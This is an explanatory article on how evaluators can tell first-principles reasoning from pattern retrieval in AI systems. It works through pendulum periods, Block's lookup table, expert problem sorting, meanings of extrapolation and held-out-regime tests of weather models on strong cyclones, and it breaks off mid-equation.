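# Telling first-principles reasoning apart from pattern retrieval in tests of AI scientific ability

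## What counts as reasoning from first principles

First-principles reasoning means working an answer out from the laws that govern a situation. In tests of AI, it is usually contrasted with retrieval, which means finding a stored text, formula or solution template that matches the question and reusing it. Because the two often produce the same answer, telling them apart has become a research problem.

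Most of the systems being tested are language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in text and produces more text, a piece at a time. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of writing, called the training data, and then train it further to give useful answers. Such writing includes textbooks, lecture notes and worked homework problems. Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share each model gets right. Two familiar benchmarks are MATH, a collection of contest problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

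A score like that counts right answers but doesn't record how the program reached them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as underdetermination, meaning that the final answer alone cannot identify the process behind it, because quite different processes can lead to the same answer. Teachers have this problem with students too, but a teacher knows roughly what a student has read. Nobody has read all of a language model's training data, and outsiders usually cannot see any of it.

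### A pendulum with two right formulas

The school formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing there and back is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g, the acceleration of falling bodies, is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a small weight on a light string one metre long, it gives 2.01 seconds. The derivation approximates the sine of the string's angle from the vertical by the angle itself, which makes the result about a fifth of a percent too short for a swing of 10 degrees to either side.

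Now pull the weight out until the string is horizontal, 90 degrees from the vertical, and let go. Energy conservation handles this case without the approximation. As the weight falls, the energy it loses in height turns into energy of motion. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, the weight is L cos θ below its starting height, so its speed is √(2gL cos θ). Divide each short stretch of the arc by the speed there, add up the times from the horizontal to the lowest point, and multiply by four for the full swing:

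T = 4 √(L/2g) × ∫ dθ/√(cos θ), with θ running from 0 to 90 degrees

The integral comes to about 2.622 and the period to 2.37 seconds, 18% longer than the school formula gives.

This pendulum question looks like a good test because an answer of 2.01 suggests that the solver used the familiar small-swing formula, while 2.37 suggests that the solver worked from the underlying physics. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that language models may default to standard textbook approximations without checking that they hold. One of their examples is the harmonic oscillator, which approximates a pendulum when the swings are small.

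The large-swing formula is also in textbooks. Physicists have long written the period as the school value multiplied by 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …, where θ is the release angle in radians. Three terms of the series give 2.36 seconds at 90 degrees, and a fourth brings it to 2.37. A solver could also have memorized the fact that a 90-degree release stretches the period by a factor of 1.18. The better answer therefore proves that the solver had more than the school formula, but not that it derived anything. Nor does the school value of 2.01 seconds prove that a solver cannot reason, since a physicist in a hurry might overlook the angle and give the same answer.

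### Five processes behind one answer

Arguments about whether a model "just memorised" something tend to run together several things that fail in different places.

The crudest form of retrieval is verbatim memory. The training data contained this question and its answer, 2.37, and the model reproduces the text. If the string were 1.3 metres long instead, a model relying only on this memory could not answer. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "memorization" for this near-exact reproduction. It can happen when the training data contains test questions, which evaluators call contamination.

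Recall of a formula or template is much more flexible. The solver recognises a pendulum problem, recalls the series and puts in the numbers, so a longer string or the Moon's gravity causes no difficulty. Much competent examination work is done this way. The method fails when a problem resembles the template but violates one of the template's assumptions, as the 90-degree release violates the school formula's assumption that the swing is small.

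Interpolation needs only known cases on either side of the new one, not a formula. Someone who had timed releases at 80 and 100 degrees, and recorded periods of 2.28 and 2.47 seconds, could average them to estimate 2.38 seconds at 90 degrees. That estimate is within half a percent of the true period and uses no physics. Extending the same straight line to 170 degrees gives 3.14 seconds, but the real period is 4.89. Such errors are the usual risk in extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the known cases.

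The calculation with the integral was a deduction from a known law. Such a deduction has an advantage when there is no formula to recall. If the string catches on a peg halfway down, or if the pendulum is replaced by a bead sliding without friction along an oddly bent wire, energy conservation still determines the speed at every height, and adding up the times for each small stretch of the path still gives the period.

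Discovering a new law means reasoning from cases to a rule, the reverse of deduction. A solver who hasn't been given energy conservation must notice from measurements of falling and swinging weights that, say, the square of the speed at the bottom grows in proportion to the drop, then guess that this holds for every path. Discovery and deduction are separate abilities, though people often treat discovery as the real test of deduction. Most working physicists deduce from known laws throughout their careers and never find a new one. A model that fails to discover a law may still deduce well from the laws in its training data.

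### Dependence on the law

Most people use "first-principles reasoning" to mean the fourth process, which suggests a definition. First-principles reasoning is producing an answer that depends on the governing laws, so that it changes correctly when those laws change and stays the same when only surface details change. A governing law is a compact rule, such as Newton's law of gravitation, that fixes how a system behaves across many situations. Surface details include calling the weight a lantern or writing a metre as a hundred centimetres.

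Suppose that the energy needed to lift a weight were proportional to the square of its height above the lowest point of the swing, and that lifting it one metre took the same energy as it does now. The weight released from the horizontal would still pass the bottom at 4.43 metres per second. But the steps that gave 2.37 seconds would now give 1.95, and a gentle 10-degree swing would take more than 13 seconds instead of two. Neither textbook formula predicts this pattern. A solver who had derived the first answer would only need to change the line for the energy, while one who had recalled it would have to start again.

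Levesque (2014) similarly argues in *On Our Best Behaviour* that the science of AI should be about "the behaviour itself, what it depends on, and how it can be achieved", rather than a good imitation produced by shortcuts.

Nwadike and colleagues instead define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in the question to those in the answer. The solver uses what it has found so far to choose the next step and to decide when to stop. They place memorization and comprehension below reasoning, and use "comprehension" to mean learned associations that survive a change of wording. Comprehension in this sense covers both template recall and interpolation.

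Each definition includes cases that the other excludes. A program that adaptively searches a physics handbook until it finds a formula that fits has carried out a search but has not derived anything from a law. A well-drilled student does the energy calculation in a fixed order without searching, but the derivation still passes the test of dependence, provided that a changed law leads to a correctly changed answer. In a similar case, Nwadike and colleagues write that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can solve the next by something like muscle memory, and its success then counts as comprehension.

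The dependence definition is more useful for judging how a model will do in unfamiliar conditions, where its answers still need to follow the law, however routine the steps have become. But the search definition covers the choice of which law applies and which approximation is safe, which dependence leaves out. That choice is often the hard part of research, and it looks a lot like search.

### Block's lookup table

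Any definition of reasoning from first principles has to deal with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as a counterexample to purely behavioural accounts of intelligence. Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a very large team writing out all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, and recording them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each further message from the judge, the machine picks from the conversations that match everything typed so far and prints the next sentence, until the hour ends. A longer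 tape would handle any longer test of fixed length.

Block judged that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block's machine is a bigger problem than it first appears for a definition that requires answers to depend on the laws. Asked about the 90-degree pendulum, it prints 2.37. Asked about the invented world in which energy is proportional to the square of the height, it prints 1.95, because the team anticipated that question too. Its answers change exactly as they should when the laws change. If "depends on the laws" meant only a pattern in the answers, the machine would be reasoning from first principles.

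Dependence must therefore be about how the answer is produced. In a derivation, many answers follow from one statement of the law, so changing that statement changes them all, whereas changing an entry on Block's tape changes only that entry. Nothing in the machine functions as the law of energy conservation, however well its entries agree with that law.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks Block dismissed the table too quickly. Nobody has to write the entries by hand. If a computer model of a human mind is possible, automatic rules could in principle transform that program into the table, and anyone who grants mental states to the program should then hesitate to deny them to the table. He may well be right about minds, but the question about laws is narrower and easier. A booklet of pendulum periods computed from energy conservation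 is as accurate as the calculation behind it. To correct an error in the law, someone would have to redo the calculation and print a new booklet.

The other standard reply is that the table could never exist. If a problem has ten variables and each can take 100 values, a complete table needs 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, entries. Block roughly estimated that an hour of conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, made the point with addition. He imagined a person in a room who cannot add but has a book listing the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, at a time when the largest store anyone could build held about 10²⁰ numbers. A pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of digit sums and a few rules for carrying would be enough to produce the same sums. Levesque argues that a person who learns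 the pamphlet has learned to add.

Block replied, fairly, that he was targeting a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a merely logical possibility is enough to refute such a claim. An evaluator, however, is testing a physical machine of limited size. If it correctly answers questions drawn at random from a space of 10²⁰⁰, she can conclude that it is computing something, because even a store of 10²⁰ answers would cover practically none of that space.

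The argument from size rules out only a complete lookup table and doesn't show what the system computes instead. Block himself mentioned a hybrid machine that combines a modest stock of conversations with a bag of tricks and might do as well as most people. In physics, such tricks can work very well. For example, the series for a pendulum's period fits on one line and covers every length, every strength of gravity and every moderate angle without any reference to energy.

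The argument also assumes that questions come from all over the space of possible questions, but exam questions cluster around the kinds of problem that teachers like to set. A few hundred templates for these would take up very little of a modern model's capacity. Lu and colleagues complain that existing physics benchmarks consist mainly of exam-like problems with a single definite answer, the kind on which templates work best.

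### Experts retrieve too

Human physicists would fail a standard that excluded templates by forbidding all retrieval. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of the subject sorted 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved similar objects, such as rotating discs or blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same principle, such as energy conservation or Newton's second law. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

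To check their interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the applicable laws varied roughly independently. One pair differed only in the final question. A novice sorted the problems by their objects and was misled by two momentum problems that the experimenters had worded in terms of energy. A physics professor sorted them by law and disagreed with the experimenters' classification on only one problem.

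Experts can retrieve a principle quickly and then test whether it applies. In a further study, two physicists thought aloud while choosing an approach, and one of them had a candidate principle in mind after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. In a problem about a block that falls onto a spring, the words "dropped" and "height" seem to have been enough to make her think of energy conservation. She then read on to check that there were definite before and after states and no friction. When Chi and colleagues asked people to say all they could about inclined planes, the experts described methods along with the conditions for using them, such as using energy conservation if the plane is smooth and including the work done by friction if it is rough. One novice also mentioned energy conservation, but never as a way to solve a problem.

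The think-aloud work used only two experts and two novices, so it is better evidence of how expertise can work than of how it always works. Experts and novices may also differ less sharply than the sorting results suggest. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes, partly with the original problems, and report results that contrast with the 1981 findings.

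Experts also retrieve, but they retrieve a law together with the conditions for its use, so their answers still depend on the law. This is why the definition requires that dependence but doesn't require solvers to start from nothing. *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) lists "pendulum" among the surface features by which novices sort problems and "energy conservation" among the deep structures that experts use. A solver who sorts the 90-degree problem under "pendulum" is likely to answer 2.01.

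### Kind or degree

A single solver can also mix retrieval and derivation. In a study by Chi and colleagues, a fourth-year undergraduate grouped problems by principle, as an expert would, and then split the force problems by whether they had pulleys, springs or inclined planes.

A neural network also need not have separate mechanisms for recalling answers and working them out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers after replacing a few percent of the sums with wrong ones. The network first learned to add, giving the true sum even on the corrupted items, and only later learned the false answers. Even then, in about half of those items, the researchers could read the first digit of the true sum from the middle of the network, before the false answer replaced it at the last layer. In a second task, about chains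 of relationships between people, they erased the intermediate name that only reasoning should require. This damaged the memorised answers as well, because recall relied on the same computation. These were toy networks with four and eight layers, and a commercial model may be organised differently.

Levesque's addition room illustrates the same point, since its pamphlet also contains a table, of ten by ten entries. He also describes a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If a person uses it repeatedly to add a list of twenty numbers, Levesque counts that as real addition, carried out in base ten billion. He would say that someone who used it once, to add a single pair, was only looking up the answer. The difference is whether the procedure extends to cases that the table does not contain.

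For one answer and one change to a law, the distinction between first-principles reasoning and pattern retrieval is all-or-nothing, because the process either carries the change through to the right new answer or does not. But a solver faces many laws and many possible changes, and will follow some and miss others. First-principles reasoning in a person or model is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the range of changes over which the answers still follow the law.

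Reasoning from first principles is also relative to a starting point. For the pendulum, energy conservation follows from Newton's laws of motion, so a student who starts with energy conservation has recalled a result that another student would derive. Saying that a model reasons from first principles is therefore not very informative without stating which laws it started from and how much the test's designers changed them.

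## Interpolation, extrapolation and the regime a test leaves out

A test designer can also keep the laws unchanged and ask about conditions the solver has not seen. The straight line through two moderate pendulum swings failed badly at 170 degrees, so if a model that had seen only moderate swings got that case right, interpolation would be an unlikely explanation. But the designer first has to decide when a case counts as outside the training data. Researchers use at least four definitions, which often classify the same case differently.

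### Four meanings of "outside the data"

The simplest definition of extrapolation is that at least one variable, taken on its own, falls outside its range in the training data. For example, releasing a pendulum from 170 degrees is extrapolation if no pendulum in the training data starts above 100 degrees.

A case can also combine familiar values in a way that is practically absent from the training data. It then lies outside the joint distribution, which describes how often values of several variables occur together. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, modelled nutrients in American lakes and warn that predictions may be unreliable when either the values or their combination is unfamiliar. New combinations are easy to overlook. *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea* reports larger gaps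 in survey coverage for sea temperature, plankton growth and the energy of currents together than for any one alone.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the data. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two variables, each example can be plotted as a nail in a board, and a rubber band stretched around all the nails marks the edge of the hull. *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, a paper on ecological forecasting, starts from this definition.

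Physicists tend to care more about the regime than about whether a case is interpolation or extrapolation. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same effects dominate, such as speeds far below that of light. A case is outside the regime of the training data when other effects dominate, whether it lies between the training examples or beyond them.

Suppose the training data cover a one-metre pendulum released at 5 and at 90 degrees, and a four-metre pendulum released only at 5 degrees. A four-metre pendulum released at 90 degrees combines a familiar length with a familiar angle, but it lies outside the triangle that forms the data's convex hull. This case involves little new physics, because the data already include a large swing and show that, at 5 degrees, the longer pendulum's period is twice the shorter one's. Doubling the one-metre pendulum's period at 90 degrees, 2.37 seconds,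 gives the right answer of 4.74 seconds.

A test question can fall within the range of the training data but in a regime the data leave out. For example, a model trained on the densities of ice and steam could be asked for the density of water at 20 °C. That temperature is inside the range, and therefore the convex hull, of the training temperatures, but the data include no liquid. Ice has a density of about 917 kilograms per cubic metre and steam less than 1, so no average of the two can reach liquid water's 998.

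Whether a test case counts as extrapolation also depends on the choice of variables. In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the motion of two weights hanging on springs, one below the other. They then multiplied every quantity involving mass in their ordinary test cases by a factor between three and seven, which leaves the path of the weights unchanged. The error of a network that used the raw numbers rose from 0.0055 to 0.367. The error of a second network, which used only ratios without units, such as one mass divided by the other, rose only from 0.0061 to 0.0089. The masses in the new cases were far outside the training range, but the ratios were still within it.

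Climate scientists use the same method. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the climate warms, the amount of water vapour in the air goes well past its old range, but relative humidity, the ratio of that vapour to the most the air can hold, still lies mostly between 0 and 1. A model given relative humidity therefore has to extrapolate less, because a scientist has already put some of the physics into its inputs.

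A language model has probably read about most textbook regimes, so researchers often define the regime by a formula instead. A question is out of regime if the formula most people would use no longer holds. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote matched problems about 72 mechanisms, mostly atmospheric, and moved each problem across the boundary by changing one sentence. For example, the extra heating from a small rise in carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the rise. But for a doubling from 280 parts per million, the linear formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic one gives 3.71.

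Across 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on problems outside the regime where the familiar formula holds. Between 32 and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of what that formula would give. Supplying the right formula closed most of the gap, but warning that the familiar one fails recovered at most 8.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash often used the familiar formula even after judging it invalid. This looks very much like recalling a template without regard to the conditions under which it holds.

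The weakness isn't universal. On a related set of 46 problems, every frontier model scored 97 to 99% when allowed to reason at length before answering. Since the correct formulas are also in textbooks, those scores may reflect the kind of retrieval that Chi and colleagues saw in experts, who recall a principle along with the conditions for using it. The scores therefore don't show that the models can extrapolate beyond their training data.

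### Almost everything is outside the hull

The convex hull definition stops being useful when each example has many variables, though it looks like the most rigorous of the four. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 1,000 independent measurements. A new example from the same distribution has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range on any one measurement. It has about an 86% chance of falling outside the range on at least one, which is enough to put it outside the hull.

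*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) supports its claim with a 1988 theorem about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion points, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

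Even if images vary in only a few ways that matter, the hull may still need exponentially many points. Balestriero and his co-authors found this in an extreme case, data lying along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. They also used a neural network to turn each image in three standard collections into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers at random, 90 to 95% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the shares fell to 14%, 0% and 1% for the three collections.

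Image classifiers are very accurate on test images outside the convex hull of their training data, and nobody thinks they work out what a cat looks like from the laws of optics. If success outside the hull proved reasoning, nearly every success in machine learning would count as reasoning. Adding a few hundred irrelevant measurements to the data for each pendulum, such as the room's temperature and the colour of the string, would put almost every new pendulum outside the hull without changing the physics.

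Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a network's last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the answer. Most test examples do fall inside the hull there. He also found that an example's closeness to the training examples tracks accuracy better than whether it falls inside the hull. By contrast, *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the hull a key role in assessing how well algorithms generalise. The hull may therefore have some use in predicting errors, but it has very little as a test of reasoning, because whether an example falls inside it depends on the layer or the list of variables that the evaluator picks.

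### Slow objects and fast ones

A test that leaves out a physical regime avoids this problem, but it can still ask for something that no reasoner could deliver. Kinetic energy, the energy that an object has because it is moving, is a good example. Newtonian physics gives

E = ½mv²

for an object of mass m and speed v. Relativity gives

E = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed the two differ by less than 1%. At nine tenths, the relativistic energy is about 3.2 times the Newtonian one.

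Suppose a model trains on objects moving at up to a tenth of light speed, with measurement errors of 1%. The Newtonian and relativistic formulas for kinetic energy both fit these data. If the model then uses ½mv² at nine tenths of light speed, its answer will be badly wrong, but a physicist in 1850 would have given the same answer through sound reasoning. Failing to extrapolate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to reason. The data underdetermine the law, just as an answer can underdetermine the process that produced it.

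Better instruments don't remove the problem. Errors of 0.1% would rule out Newton's formula, but ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c²) would still fit, and at nine tenths of light speed it gives only half the right energy. Less physical rules fit too, if they are flexible enough inside the data. They differ in how they carry on beyond it:

| Behaviour beyond a tenth of light speed | Energy at nine tenths, in units of mc² |
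|---|---|
| Repeat the last known value | 0.005 |
| Continue in a straight line | 0.086 |
| ½mv² | 0.405 |
| ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c²) | 0.651 |
| Relativistic formula | 1.294 |

Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit its data equally well, and this shapes its predictions beyond that data. As Beucler and colleagues describe, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) finds the closest training examples and returns their outputs, as in the first row. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), these networks usually extrapolate poorly on nonlinear tasks because their outputs become linear not far beyond the training data. They therefore can't continue even the v² in Newton's formula. *When Do Neural Networks Learn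 World Models?* (2025) reports better extrapolation, including on thrown and colliding objects, after changing the basic functions from which the network builds its answer.

A bigger network doesn't necessarily extrapolate better. In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) studied extrapolation across a class of symmetry transformations and traced the failures to the assumption behind the learning method, not to the network's capacity.

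Every method needs assumptions of this kind. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort them into three groups: a fixed form of equation, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, and a known mechanism such as a physical law. One version of their method assumes that a curve never bends more sharply outside the data than inside. Given perfect data on kinetic energy up to a tenth of light speed, it would predict a value between 0.406 and 0.421 mc² at nine tenths of light speed, less than a third of the true value. The error comes from the assumption rather than the method. The assumption is false for fast objects, but no one could tell this from the slow data.

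### What could settle the choice

Scientists often use simplicity to choose between laws. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searches for formulas and keeps the most accurate one at each level of complexity, measured in bits. From data on mass, speed, the speed of light and kinetic energy, it kept four formulas, including Newton's and Einstein's. Einstein's is longer but more accurate. Without the fast objects, Newton's formula, at about 13.6 bits, would fit just as well, so choosing the simpler formula would select the wrong law.

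Symmetry can mislead in the same way. Every physical formula must give the same predictions whether someone measures in metres or feet, which is a kind of symmetry. If the only available quantities are mass and speed, the formula for energy must be E = (some number) × mv², and measurements of slow objects set the number at one half. Villar and colleagues give a historical parallel involving the light from a hot body. Given the wavelength, the temperature, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant (which relates temperature to energy), the units allow only one formula. It fits the measurements at long wavelengths but fails at short ones, because the list lacks a constant that Planck introduced around 1900. Their method cannot identify such a missing constant.

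*Into the danger zone* (2026) builds on analytic continuation, the classical result that the values of a sufficiently smooth function on any small stretch determine it everywhere it extends. Relativistic kinetic energy is such a function below the speed of light, so in principle its values at low speeds determine its values at high speeds. But predicting those values without knowing the formula would require low-speed measurements of almost unlimited precision.

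Einstein settled the matter in 1905 by deriving the relativistic formula from two further assumptions, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that all of them measure the same speed of light. His reasons for these assumptions came from electromagnetism, so a solver with only a table of slow objects and their energies has no access to them, however well it thinks.

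### Why laws extrapolate and networks usually don't

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, try to define precisely what physical laws have that neural networks lack. They accept that the true function could take any values outside the data, so they need a rule for which functions should count. They consider only functions with an explicit formula. Each of these satisfies a differential equation, which relates a function to its own rates of change. For example, a sine wave satisfies y″ = −y. They treat a function as simpler if its equation takes fewer bits to write down, and they call one model a better extrapolator than another if it does better on the simpler functions.

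Dakhmouche and Gorji's explanation is that networks have too little variety in their building blocks. They prove that if everything a model can produce is a sum of pieces that all satisfy one linear differential equation, then some smooth function fits the training data as closely as you like but lies as far as you like from anything the model can produce. Sines and cosines of a single frequency, for example, never add up to exponential growth. The equations of fluid flow, by contrast, cover both smooth and turbulent flow with the same few terms.

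This theorem is weaker than it sounds. The proof covers only linear equations with constant coefficients, and the function that the model misses may not be simple. A valid physical law that permits only oscillations would fail in the same way, so the theorem alone doesn't favour laws over networks.

Their other theorem concerns networks with one input and one output, built from tanh or sigmoid units. Each unit's output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Far enough from the training data, every unit in the first layer has levelled off, so the later layers receive nearly constant inputs and the network's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. How far from the data this happens depends on the network's weights, and the theorem sets no limit on that distance.

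Dakhmouche and Gorji then compared an ordinary sigmoid network with one that adds together subnetworks of different depths, which gives it more varied building blocks. Outside the training range, the modified network reduced the average squared error from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic curve. On a tanh curve the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076, presumably because tanh flattens out and the ordinary network tends to do the same. On real electricity data, the improvement was 23% over the shortest forecasting window and about 1% over the longest. The modified network follows the sine wave further, but it has not found the rule that would continue the wave forever, because it still consists of sigmoid units and by their theorem must also level off eventually.

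### What a held-out-regime test needs

A held-out-regime test removes every example of one regime from the training data and then tests the model on that regime. Removing everything with a certain label is often not enough to make the model extrapolate. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests that left out groups such as all materials containing one element or all crystals with one symmetry. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. In one database, a neural network accounted for over 95% of the variation in 85% of the tests that left out an element. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68% of them.

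Most of the left-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Training data with no cubic crystals, for example, still contain crystals that are slightly distorted cubes. Where the left-out materials were different, the models did badly. In one database, 87% of the oxygen compounds were unlike anything in training, and on these the network accounted for almost none of the variation. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, a hundredfold increase in training data made the error five times larger. A test designer therefore has to check the training data for close equivalents of the left-out cases under other labels, including similar events in other places, which matter a great deal in the storm experiments of the next section.

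The information left after the removal must also determine the answer. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of extrapolation. In its example, a biologist has seen cells with each of three genes switched off singly and wants to predict the effect of switching off two at once. The single-gene results determine the answer if the effects add up in a suitable sense, but may not if the genes interact in some other way. The kinetic-energy test fails this condition when the solver has only data on slow objects, but would meet it if the solver were also given Einstein's two principles.

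The test also needs a baseline that uses the law, to show that the question is answerable and how much error to expect from a solver that has the physics right. For simple systems this can be an exact solution. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) uses a diffusion problem because a known formula gives the correct value at every place and time. For harder systems the baseline can be a numerical simulation, or a network whose training includes the governing equation. In *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025), a study of the magnetic field of a fusion plasma, all the models did worse outside the training range. In two extreme cases the network trained on data alone failed completely, and including the equation in training prevented this.

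Finally, the designer should check that removing a regime has not reduced accuracy on familiar cases, since a model trained on less data may be worse at everything. The designer can do this by training a second copy with the regime left in and comparing the two on those cases. Comparisons between different kinds of model need a similar check. The two networks that Villar and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate on ordinary pendulums, so general quality cannot explain why one had about 40 times the error of the other once the masses changed. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) extends this kind of control to the training mix, forecast length, pretraining, model size and architecture, varying each separately over 60,000 measurements.

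## Weather models tested on storms and heat they were not trained on

Weather forecasting suits held-out-regime tests because physics-based and learned models do the same job, but only the physics-based models start from physical laws. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate step by step how conditions change. A learned model is a neural network that usually contains none of these equations. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the next input until it reaches the forecast date. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which also runs the leading physics-based forecasts.

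The training data for learned weather models are public and dated. An experimenter can therefore remove the dates when strong hurricanes occurred, retrain a model, and see how it performs without them in its training data. Outsiders cannot do this with the text used to train a commercial language model. The same equations govern weak and strong storms, so a physics-based model needs no examples of strong storms to forecast one.

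### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this experiment on FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes comparatively little compute to train. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. The researchers measured strength by air pressure at sea level, which falls as a cyclone strengthens. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they deleted every snapshot in which this pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above.

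They compared this version with four others. The first was trained on the full data. The second left out the same number of snapshots as this version, chosen at random from the same seasons, but kept all the strong cyclones, to control for the smaller training set. The third left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fourth only in the North Atlantic. Because training starts from random numbers, the researchers trained five copies of each version, 25 models in all. Each model took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

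The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were roughly Category 5, meaning their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. For each storm, the researchers ran every copy 51 times, each time from a slightly different estimate of the initial weather.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full-data copies showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, about a day late, as did those from the copies with random deletions. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly regain strength, and none of their forecasts showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals in five days. The actual minimum in ERA5 was about 960 hectopascals, according to a *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

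The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached the 988 threshold, the copies trained without strong cyclones tracked its growth for about a day. Then the strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely passed 980. When the forecast began a day after the storm had crossed the threshold, these copies predicted that it would weaken, back towards the range of the training data. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

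Lower overall accuracy cannot explain the failure. The copies trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on everyday weather worldwide, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The training data for these copies also included low pressure, because the researchers kept winter storms from outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hectopascals. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour. In the tropics, wind strengthens steeply as pressure falls, but farther from the equator very low pressure often comes with weak wind. The training range therefore included the pressure of a Category 5 storm, but not its combination with tropical conditions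 and strong wind.

Removing strong cyclones from only one basin had a much smaller effect. The copies trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast that every test storm there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the full-data copies. Copies trained without strong North Atlantic storms gave similar results. This surprised the researchers because the inputs carry indirect information about location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. But about 51% of the deleted strong-cyclone data came from the western Pacific and only 9% from the North Atlantic, so the copies without strong Atlantic storms still had nearly all the examples.

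Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a law. Away from the surface, the air circling a tropical cyclone approximately obeys gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

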